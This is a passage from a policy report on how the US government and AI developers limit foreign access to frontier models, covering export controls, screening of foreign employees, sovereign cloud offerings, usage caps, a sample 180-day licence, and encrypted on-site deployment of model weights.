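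The order does not define "trusted partner" or mention foreign partners. It also does not limit critical infrastructure to American infrastructure, so a Japanese power company could fit the wording. But the examples elsewhere in the order are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and its stated purpose is to strengthen the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners and notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" either. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale expects developers and officials to negotiate who receives a model, how they handle its weights and how long the early window lasts.

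The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees a stark contradiction between that sentence and the export controls the Commerce Department imposed ten days later. The contradiction is clearer in policy than in law, because the sentence covers only that section and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers. Even if a developer selected a foreign company and the White House agreed, the Commerce Department could still require a licence under its own powers.

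Officials finished the detailed framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* describes it based on accounts from people whom officials had briefed. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the government's review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials take part in the review rather than a single office, so an outsider would not know whom to approach.

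Fortune (2026) reports that the public has not seen the list of trusted partners. It is also unclear whether the list can include any foreign government. Axios asked the European Union and Britain about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, but the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

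Critics with different politics have objected to the secrecy. Londoño, a scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute quoted by PBS, broadly welcomed the order but worried that such wide discretion could let officials punish companies they were in conflict with. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines an administration giving early access to one American political party and not the other. Neither offers evidence that officials have abused the selection, and outsiders would struggle to find any because the list is unpublished.

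Disclosure requirements could be a further difficulty for foreign applicants. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's summary, warns that the government may ask trusted partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. An American bank might readily accept these terms, but a French electricity company would have to consider whether its own government would let it describe the national grid's weaknesses to American officials.

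Some governments want a say in the rules for access as well as access itself. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should be included in the process, instead of having controls imposed on them, so that all apply similar standards.

### Foreign employees and technology control plans

A nationality rule also applies to the developer's own employees. The June controls cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, estimated that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States, as of July 2023, were born or educated abroad. Just Security, citing The Information, also reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea from the June order after companies objected.

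Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have handled this problem for decades with a technology control plan (TCP), a written procedure that sets out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A chip maker might keep controlled designs in one locked part of its network, give access only to screened engineers and audit the access list every few months. Most other employees could then work normally without a licence.

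In an ordinary company, sensitive information already exists in files, so a log of who opened which file shows where it went. An AI model can also produce controlled information that nobody had stored, for instance when an employee tests whether an unreleased model will help with a weapon. An article in Just Security therefore recommends that AI laboratories log what employees ask and what the model answers. The article adds that access to a model can raise export questions even when the model is not controlled, because some of its answers may be.

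The article proposes scaling screening to the damage an employee could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons and hacking abilities would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who can move raw weights or switch off safeguards would face the strictest checks, modelled on those for government security clearances. This puts the most effort into the smallest group, but it depends on the laboratory knowing who can reach the weights, and working that out is itself a security problem.

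California law complicates the deeper checks. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. An investigator looking for ties to a foreign intelligence service would not want to share the findings with that person. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs security agencies to build partnerships with AI companies, which may include help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the laboratory only a recommendation.

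A plan does not replace a licence where the law requires one. Existing exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Each licence application covers one employee and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. ITAR is stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Since a laboratory cannot always predict whether a model's answer will fall under ITAR, it may have to keep those employees out of certain weapons-related tests.

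A grantor could require the Singapore company to adopt a TCP before it got access. The plan would work reasonably well for the three Chinese engineers, because the company could keep them off the approved accounts. It would be less effective against the Chinese parent, because the managers who enforce the plan answer to that majority owner. The grantor would therefore need an outside auditor or its own access to the logs.

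### When hosted access is enough

Hosted access suits a recipient that can legally send its data to the provider, can manage without the model for a while, and would not suffer much if the provider or the provider's government saw its requests. Most office work and much programming meet these conditions. Hosted access is also much safer for the grantor.

*The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) identifies six reasons why governments want AI under domestic control. Three of them, secrecy, continuity and compliance with national law, are directly relevant to where a model runs. A local copy of someone else's model does little by itself for the other three, which are economic development, independence from a single supplier and preserving national languages.

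Secrecy can be a reason for local deployment even when the input is harmless. If a ministry asks a model to look for flaws in publicly available software, the questions reveal little, but the answers may list unpatched flaws in the ministry's own systems. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose records it possesses or controls, even if the data centre is abroad. Chavez considers a domestically controlled operator the strongest protection for the most sensitive work.

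Confidential computing is a possible middle course. The processor isolates data while working on it, so that even the data centre's operator is not supposed to be able to read it. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that at least two American cloud providers offered such services in April 2026 in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. These services cost more than standard cloud services, and CNAS says some customers cannot afford the higher price. They also create a problem for the grantor, because a provider that cannot read the recipient's questions cannot check them for misuse and would have to put any filter inside the protected system.

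The two sides' interests conflict most directly over continuity of access. A hospital or air-defence command might want a local model because a cable could break, the provider could go bankrupt or Washington could order the service to stop. A local copy helps with the first two risks. It helps with the third only if the United States cannot switch it off, but a revocable grant is meant to preserve that power. A six-month key protects the recipient from a change of policy for only six months. Chavez notes that the White House's science office, which promotes American AI to foreign governments, has offered no guarantee of uninterrupted access.

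Data law can require less than recipients assume. If a law requires only that health records stay in Germany, an American provider can comply by running the model in a German data centre. This is still hosted access because the provider controls the computers, but sending the weights out of the United States may require an export licence. If the law also requires that no foreign authority be able to demand the records, using a German data centre is not enough, because the American provider is still subject to US law.

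Keeping everything in one country can make a service less reliable. CNAS cites a March 2021 fire at the French company OVH's data centre in Strasbourg, which destroyed the data of thousands of customers who had no copy elsewhere. More recently, Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in its United Arab Emirates region and caused serious outages in banking and payments. Amazon normally offers backup across borders, but Emirati data residency rules limited it. A government that wants a local model for continuity therefore needs a second site, which adds another place from which the weights could be stolen.

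### What "sovereign" products leave with the supplier

American technology companies already sell products to governments that worry about depending on them. Chavez counted roughly 40 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in about 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the suppliers offer and describes three kinds of cloud service, which differ mainly in who operates the computers.

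| Service | Who operates it | Examples | What the supplier keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's cloud with added controls | The American supplier | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Ownership and operation |
| Partner's cloud | A local company | S3NS and Bleu in France | The underlying technology |
| Disconnected cloud | Security-cleared local staff | Google Distributed Cloud | The underlying technology, and perhaps a way to disable it |

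Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can hold their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw them, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. An encrypted local deployment uses separate keys to protect the developer's model from the customer. A government could therefore control every key to its own records and still depend on the developer for permission to run the model.

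Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues see this as an admission that the technical controls do not remove the companies from American jurisdiction. A lawsuit might delay a suspension, but customers would still lose access if the court upheld the order.

The French services put French companies in charge of American technology. The defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, while Bleu is a joint venture of French companies that uses Microsoft's. A French operator can refuse a request for data that an American one might have to obey. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is a weaker version of this. Staff who live in the EU run its daily operations separately, but Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries.

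Disconnected clouds come closest to what a defence ministry wants. They run on the customer's premises or in a secure facility without a link to the supplier's worldwide network, and some have no internet connection at all. But Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of these clouds are, and questions about whether European defence agencies that rely heavily on American suppliers are still exposed to a "kill switch".

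None of these clouds automatically comes with a frontier model. The cloud company supplies computers and software, but the model's developer has to agree separately to let the model run there. Running it in a disconnected cloud requires delivering the weights, so the developer faces the same decision as with any other local deployment. A ministry could buy the most independent cloud on the market and find that it could install only older or less capable models.

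Through OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI offers governments adapted versions of its models and, in some cases, data centres in their own countries to run them. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 such initiatives in June 2026, about half of them connected to Stargate, the company's data-centre project. The customer can adapt the model to local languages and services, but cannot inspect or change the underlying system. OpenAI can also cancel projects for business reasons. By July it had shelved its British Stargate project without any order from the US government.

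Open-weight models give customers much more control, because customers can download and run them without anyone's permission. CNAS recommends that the United States offer closed frontier models to trusted markets, and tested open-weight models to countries that will accept somewhat weaker performance in return for independence. A grantor cannot put a time limit on an open-weight model, but it may not need one if the model is weak enough to publish.

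A government can use different forms of access for different work. CNAS advises reserving confidential computing and domestic data centres for the most sensitive work, partly because of the cost. A health ministry could use an ordinary hosted model for correspondence, a model in a domestic data centre for patient records, and an open-weight model during outages. It would need a local copy of a frontier model only for work that was too secret or urgent for the hosted model and too difficult for the open-weight one.

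## Setting the legal basis, time limit, caps and conditions

A developer can limit access to its model by contract, because it can refuse customers who reject its terms. A government needs a law that gives it the power to limit access to a private company's model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department relied on export control law for this power, but lawyers have disputed whether that law covers people abroad who only send a model questions and read its answers. If it doesn't, the government cannot enforce a licence for hosted access, including any time limit and caps in it.

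### Whether access is an export

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular items. BIS can act quickly this way because it does not have to write a general rule first. The licence requirement had no end date. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individually validated licence "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

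The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can temporarily control a technology that national security depends on, if it counts as emerging or foundational. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for an item those regulations already cover if it sees an unacceptable risk of the item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

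Both grounds assume that the model is a controlled item and that giving someone access to it counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown considers both assumptions new. BIS had previously treated a model's weights or source code as controllable, but not the model itself. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that other item. Instructions for making a missile part fit the definition easily. A general-purpose model can produce such instructions, but it can also produce a lesson plan, so it is harder to say which item the model is necessary for.

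The second assumption conflicts with BIS's own advice. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies across the industry relied on those opinions. An engineer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 receives only the text of its answers. Some answers might contain controlled technology, and BIS could treat those as exports, but that is a better reason to control those answers than to control every conversation.

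The government can justify its concern about the models more easily than the breadth of its control. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. It also suggests reading the letter more narrowly, as an attempt to control dangerous outputs rather than a claim of authority over AI models in general. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. The government could give practical reasons for a wide control, such as that a user in an allied country can pass answers on or that Anthropic could not tell a Canadian user from a Russian one, but these do not show that the regulation permits it.

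Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick ended the licence requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A court could therefore decide that there is nothing left to rule on, which would leave open whether the department had the authority to issue the letter.

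Members of Congress also objected to the procedure. In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review took place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The four members also asked which criteria a licence application would have to meet, how long a decision would take and who would make it. Applicants need those answers more than they need the legal theory, because without them they cannot tell what to change to qualify.

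Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, was closer to a grant of access. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had assessed the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards in place, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to entities named in an annex. A list of names is quick to write and easy for a provider to apply. It specifies who may use the model, but the grantor must set any limits on purpose, quantity and duration separately.

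For a longer-term arrangement, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a technical description of the models it is concerned about and place them in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. This would make the rules more predictable, because every developer would know which abilities trigger a licence, but it would not by itself establish that hosted access is an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

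Companies that rent out computing power have had a similar dispute with the government. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would amend the 2018 act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items it controls. BIS pressed for the bill, which had some support from both parties, but WilmerHale reported on 18 November 2026 that it had not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

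Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that legislators think BIS lacks this power today, and WilmerHale infers something similar from the bureau's support for the bill. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to its content.

Passing the bill would settle the dispute over rented chips more clearly than the one over models. Advanced chips are already controlled items, so a power over remote access to controlled items would cover them. BIS would still have to show that a model is a controlled item, and the rule of November 2026 removed the control list's only entry written for model weights.

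### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued its interim final rule on chips rented abroad without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS will accept public comments until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this description as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

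The rule works by controlling hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case. The data centre can be in any foreign country, but National Law Review points out that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not cover computing power rented from an American site.

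TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per number*

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. As chips improve, a data centre can reach the limit with fewer of them. According to National Law Review, 334 of the newer B200 chips would be enough to exceed it.

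The threshold applies to linked data centres as well as single ones. Suppose an operator provides a Chinese company with 500 H100s in Ireland and 300 in Spain. Each site is below the threshold, at about 7.9 million and 4.7 million TPP. If the operator runs them as one pool, the total is about 12.7 million and the rule applies. A digital link is enough to combine the sites, even without a dedicated cable, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

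The rule also covers hardware that is already abroad. If the Irish operator bought its chips for European customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its permission, even though no chip has moved. A control on shipping chips has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because the chips cross a border. Treating a new rental contract as a transfer is closer to regulating a service, which is where WilmerHale most doubts BIS's authority.

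Data centres that already provide this much computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, so it is not entirely clear what an operator would be violating if it missed the deadline. The most credible threat is probably that BIS would stop the operator from buying more chips.

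Suppliers must obtain information about the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its clients, including whether companies or people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Even when no licence is needed, the supplier must tell the recipient in writing that providing computing power above the threshold to covered companies would require one.

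Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers indirect customers. BIS counts computing power as provided "for" a covered company when a customer from elsewhere uses it to train a model for that company, helps with the training, or supplies the company with models. A Korean firm that rents 900 H100s in Ireland to train a model for a Chinese retailer would therefore be covered. The amount of computing power to count is harder to calculate when the Korean firm supplies one finished model to a hundred customers, only one of which is Chinese.

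This is the closest the rule comes to controlling access to a model, but the 12,000,000 TPP threshold caps computing power, not use of a model. It does not limit how many questions a covered company can ask, what it can ask about or which model it can use. The rule would not cover a Chinese company that queried a model running in Virginia. Anthropic would still refuse such a customer, but under its own sales policy rather than the rule.

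An older control has a different threshold. In 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or another listed country. It now interprets those words as covering any data centre where such a company has remote use of more than half the computing power, and says they always had this meaning. The two controls cover different customers. The older control applies to a Chinese company renting 60 of a data centre's 100 H100s, because it has more than half the capacity, even though it uses less than 1 million TPP. The new control applies to a company renting 2,000 of 10,000 chips, because it far exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, even though it has only a fifth of the capacity.

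Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that, as recently as May 2025, BIS described renting chips to train models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military intelligence use. That is milder than saying the arrangement needed a licence whenever the Chinese company was the main user. BIS is now inviting companies to report their own past violations.

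The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own requirement, with an exception for approved entities. Recipients in the five countries do not need a licence if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and the exporter sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

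### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a more ambitious attempt to control AI with numerical limits. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement depending on the recipient's country. The United States and 18 allies had almost unrestricted access, arms-embargoed countries and Macau had almost no access, and access for every other country was capped.

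Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes several levels of cap for the middle group. A single company could receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s. Each country had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. Data centre companies that met detailed security requirements could apply for a separate allowance. BIS set that allowance at a cluster size it thought would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need.

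The largest American cloud companies faced percentage limits instead. An authorisation let them build data centres abroad without a licence for each one, provided they kept at least half of their controlled computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the allied group (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

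The rule controlled closed, or unpublished, model weights if training the model had taken at least 10^26 computational operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could send controlled weights to most countries without a licence if they stored them securely. Other transfers to the middle group faced a presumption of denial. BIS also claimed authority over closed weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, though Gibson Dunn doubted that it could enforce this.

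Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS rescinded it without ever enforcing it, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nobody therefore knows how well the rule's caps would have worked.

The most useful criticism concerned who would be bound by the caps. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, objected that the country quotas applied to many ordinary computing products, regardless of their use or the size of the customer's cluster. Allied governments could also object to BIS's choice of which countries to cap, since Portugal, a founding member of NATO, had a cap while Spain was among the 18 allies without one.

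### What a cap can count

Caps on users, tokens, computing power and capability are easy to state as a number or a test, but none directly measures the harm a recipient could do.

| Cap | What it limits | How a recipient could evade it | Whom it could bind wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | People with a login | Share logins, or relay questions through an approved user | Organisations with many occasional users |
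| Tokens | Text the model processes or writes | Spread work over several accounts | Legitimate users with large files or long tasks |
| Computing power | Chips available to the recipient | Rent from unconnected suppliers | Large harmless projects |
| Capability | What the model can do | Divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps | Defenders who need the blocked ability |

A cap on users is the easiest cap to combine with customer checks, because every login belongs to someone the grantor has approved. But it does little to limit the amount of use. One person can start a hundred automated agents (programs that use the model to carry out long tasks on their own), and each may produce more text in a day than a hundred people could type. A user cap therefore works best as a limit on who sees the model's answers.

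Tokens measure volume better, but the danger of an answer has little to do with its length. A working method for breaking into a power station's control system might take 3,000 tokens, while a hospital summarising patient records could use millions a day without producing anything dangerous. The same text can also take more tokens in one language than another, so equal caps may give a ministry working in Burmese less useful output than one working in English. Token caps are more useful against distillation, which requires a large volume of answers.

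Computing power matters most for recipients that train or run models themselves. But TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do. A company that rents 757 H100s is just below the November threshold whether it rents them for a month or a year, but it gets about 12 times as much computation in a year. At 40 per cent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 757 H100s could perform about 10^25 operations in a year, a tenth of the amount that triggered the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. A cap on chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use, would limit the total but could still allow a short, intense training run.

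BIS's November rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the preamble appears to require operators of these systems to get a licence after 90 days, and advises them to confirm the exemption before relying on it. An exemption by purpose also requires checks on how the chips are used, because the same chips can train language models.

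Capability is closest to what worries governments, but it is the hardest to measure. The Diffusion Rule used training computation, which BIS considered a reasonable proxy for performance, but the proxy weakens as developers learn to get the same performance with less computation. Testing capability directly would be better, though testers can miss an ability that a more skilful user later finds. A provider can also cap capability by refusing certain requests. That makes the model less useful to the defenders for whom many of these grants exist, since they may need a working attack to confirm that a flaw is real.

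Caps can also be relative. In January 2026, BIS changed its policy on certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition limits total shipments of a product to those destinations to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The limit grows with American sales, so BIS does not have to revise a fixed number every year. For hosted access, a grantor could limit foreign users to a share of the provider's capacity. That would protect domestic customers from shortages but would do nothing about misuse, because a small share of a very large service could still be a lot of use.

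The most sensible combination for a grant of hosted access is a cap on the number of named users, a token cap and limits on the most dangerous capabilities. A computing cap adds little when the recipient does not control the chips.

### How long a grant should last

A time limit should partly depend on the open-weight lag, which is the delay between the release of the best closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. If anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting the original no longer keeps that capability from people who have the chips to run it.

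The grantor can estimate how much of the original's lead will remain when a grant ends:

*remaining lead = open-weight lag − age of the model at the start − length of the grant*

Suppose a six-month grant begins when the model is one month old. If open models lagged by 12 months, the planning figure behind the Diffusion Rule's data centre allowance, they would still be five months from catching up when the grant expired. If they lagged by six months, they would catch up a month before it expired. If they lagged by three months, they would catch up after two months of access, and the recipient would spend the other four complying with restrictions that no longer had much purpose.

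A short lag therefore makes a long grant less dangerous, rather than justifying a short one, and gives the grantor a reason to remove restrictions early. The Diffusion Rule did this automatically by exempting closed models less powerful than the best published model. A licence could similarly require a review as soon as an open-weight model matches the licensed model on agreed tests.

The tests have to cover the ability that justified the licence. An open model might match a closed one at mathematics and general knowledge but remain well behind at finding software flaws, so an average score could make the lead appear to have ended before it had. The lag could lengthen if leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models.

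A licence should also name a particular version of the model. If it covers whichever model is the provider's latest, the recipient always has access to the frontier. A grantor may want that for a close ally, but should choose it deliberately, because a licence based on tests of one model could otherwise end up covering a much more capable one.

The main reason to keep grants short is that recipients change. Owners sell companies, employees leave, and governments change policy. With a six-month term, the grantor checks for such changes twice a year. A one-month term would keep the information more current, but both sides would spend much of each month on the next application. The right length also depends on the form of access. A grantor can end hosted access at any time, so the term can be longer than for a local copy that keeps working until its key expires.

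### A 180-day licence

Consider a hypothetical licence for a company that runs Portugal's electricity grid. It wants hosted access to a frontier model so that its engineers can find flaws in the software that controls the network. The grantor allows 200 named users and 2 billion output tokens over 180 days. Spread evenly, the allowance is:

*2,000,000,000 ÷ (200 × 180) ≈ 55,600 tokens per user per day*

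That is about 42,000 English words, which would take an engineer about three hours to read. If the engineers work only five days a week, the figure rises to about 77,800 tokens per working day. The cap is generous for people asking questions but much tighter for automated agents, which can use tens of thousands of tokens examining a single program. The licence also has to define output, because many models write intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the allowance would run out much sooner if that reasoning counted.

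A total cap does not limit how fast the company uses its allowance. If the model writes 100 tokens a second and the company runs 100 sessions at once, it could use all 2 billion tokens in about 56 hours. Someone with a stolen login could do so over a weekend. The grantor could add a daily ceiling of 33 million tokens, three times the average. The engineers could still have busy days, but the allowance would last at least 60 days, leaving time to notice unusual use.

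The grantor might write the other conditions as follows.

| Subject | Draft condition |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | The company may use the model only to find and repair flaws in software that runs its own network. It may test attacks only on an isolated copy of that software. |
| Onward transfer | Only the 200 named users may log in. The company may send findings to the maker of the affected software and to Portugal's cybersecurity authority, but to nobody else without the grantor's written consent. |
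| Reporting | By the first working day of each month, the company reports its active users, the tokens each used and the systems they examined. It reports a lost login or suspected misuse within 24 hours, and a planned change of ownership 30 days in advance. |
| Renewal | Access ends on day 180 unless the grantor renews it in writing. The company applies by day 120, and the grantor replies by day 150. Unused tokens do not carry over. |

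The purpose condition is narrower than "cybersecurity", which could include attacking someone else's network. But what the Portuguese engineers learn can still apply outside Portugal. Grid operators in different countries often buy control software from the same manufacturers, so a flaw the engineers find may also exist in the Polish or American grid. The onward-transfer condition therefore has to cover findings as well as logins, and it should continue after day 180. The exception for the software's maker is necessary because the grid company usually cannot repair the maker's code itself.

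The monthly report follows the schedule in the November rule but covers tokens instead of chips. The provider can check the token figures against its own records, but it may not know whether the engineers examined the systems they listed. Katten advises data centres to include in their contracts rights to audit, suspend and terminate, a ban on resale, and a statement of how the customer will use the computing power. The same terms would suit this licence. An auditor could compare a sample of the company's repair records with its reports.

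The developer should include all the conditions in its own contract with the grid company, even if the US government also issues a licence. If a court later ruled that hosted access is not an export, the government would lose its power to enforce the licence, but the contract would still bind the company. The government could still ask the developer not to renew, but the developer would be free to refuse.

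The renewal dates give the company at least 30 days' notice of a refusal. When considering a renewal, the grantor should look at how many flaws the engineers have repaired, whether the company kept to its conditions and whether an open-weight model can now do the same work. A company that used only 300 million tokens probably does not need another 2 billion, but one that reached the cap in four months might deserve more if it explains why in its reports. If the company wants to move to the provider's next model, it should apply again, because the grantor assessed only the old model.

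## Preventing the copying and retention of model weights

The grid company in the 180-day example uses a model on the developer's computers. If it wanted to run the model in its own control centre, the developer would have to deliver the weights in a form that the company's machines could use but its staff could not read.

Developers have mostly avoided the copying of model weights by keeping their best models on computers they control. In July 2026, Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* described closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini as running only on the provider's servers. By December, Amazon's cloud company and Anthropic were bringing frontier models to customers' own sites, Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*. The supplier's staff may still operate the machines at such sites, so location alone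 does not determine how safe the weights are. The chip maker NVIDIA has published a design for the harder case, in which the customer controls the computers and the developer still wants to keep its model secret.

### Running a model that the recipient cannot read

Ordinary encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, notes that methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for AI models. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere on the recipient's premises.

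The usual solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor and memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware disables debugging tools inside the TEE and can sign an attestation of the software running there.

1. The developer approves the serving software, which loads the model and answers requests, and records its *measurement*, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
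2. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them. It gives the key to a key broker, a service that releases the key only under conditions the developer has set.
3. The recipient's staff start the approved software inside a TEE.
4. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine replies with an attestation covering its main processor, its AI chips and the software's measurement. The reply includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
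5. The verifier compares the attestation with the approved values. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, it rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and unapproved chip settings.
6. The broker encrypts the key so that only this TEE can open it. Someone who relays the messages between the machine and the broker gets nothing readable.
7. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.
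8. Before its permission expires, the software has to renew it. If it cannot, it stops answering and erases the key.

Developers often use two keys, one to encrypt the weights and a second to encrypt the first key. They can then replace the second key without re-encrypting a terabyte of weights.

Attestation shows that the approved software is running, but that software may itself be unsafe. If it includes a function that exports weights, that function will still work after attestation succeeds. The developer therefore has to audit the source code for ways the weights could leak, and the recipient has to check it for ways its own data could leak. Whoever compiles the code could also add something that was not in the audited source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which the parties compile the same code separately and compare the results.

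The TEE also has to be big enough to hold the model. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) occupies 1,050 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need 14 of them, and the protection has to cover the links between the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left those links out of their 2025 paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an April review of 20 mechanisms, still described protection across several AI chips as a future feature. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises it for a whole rack of Vera Rubin chips, at close to the speed of unprotected processing. For the previous generation, Blackwell, NVIDIA reports protected speeds of up to 98 per cent of normal. These are NVIDIA's own figures, but they suggest that speed is no longer the main obstacle.

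### Who controls the key

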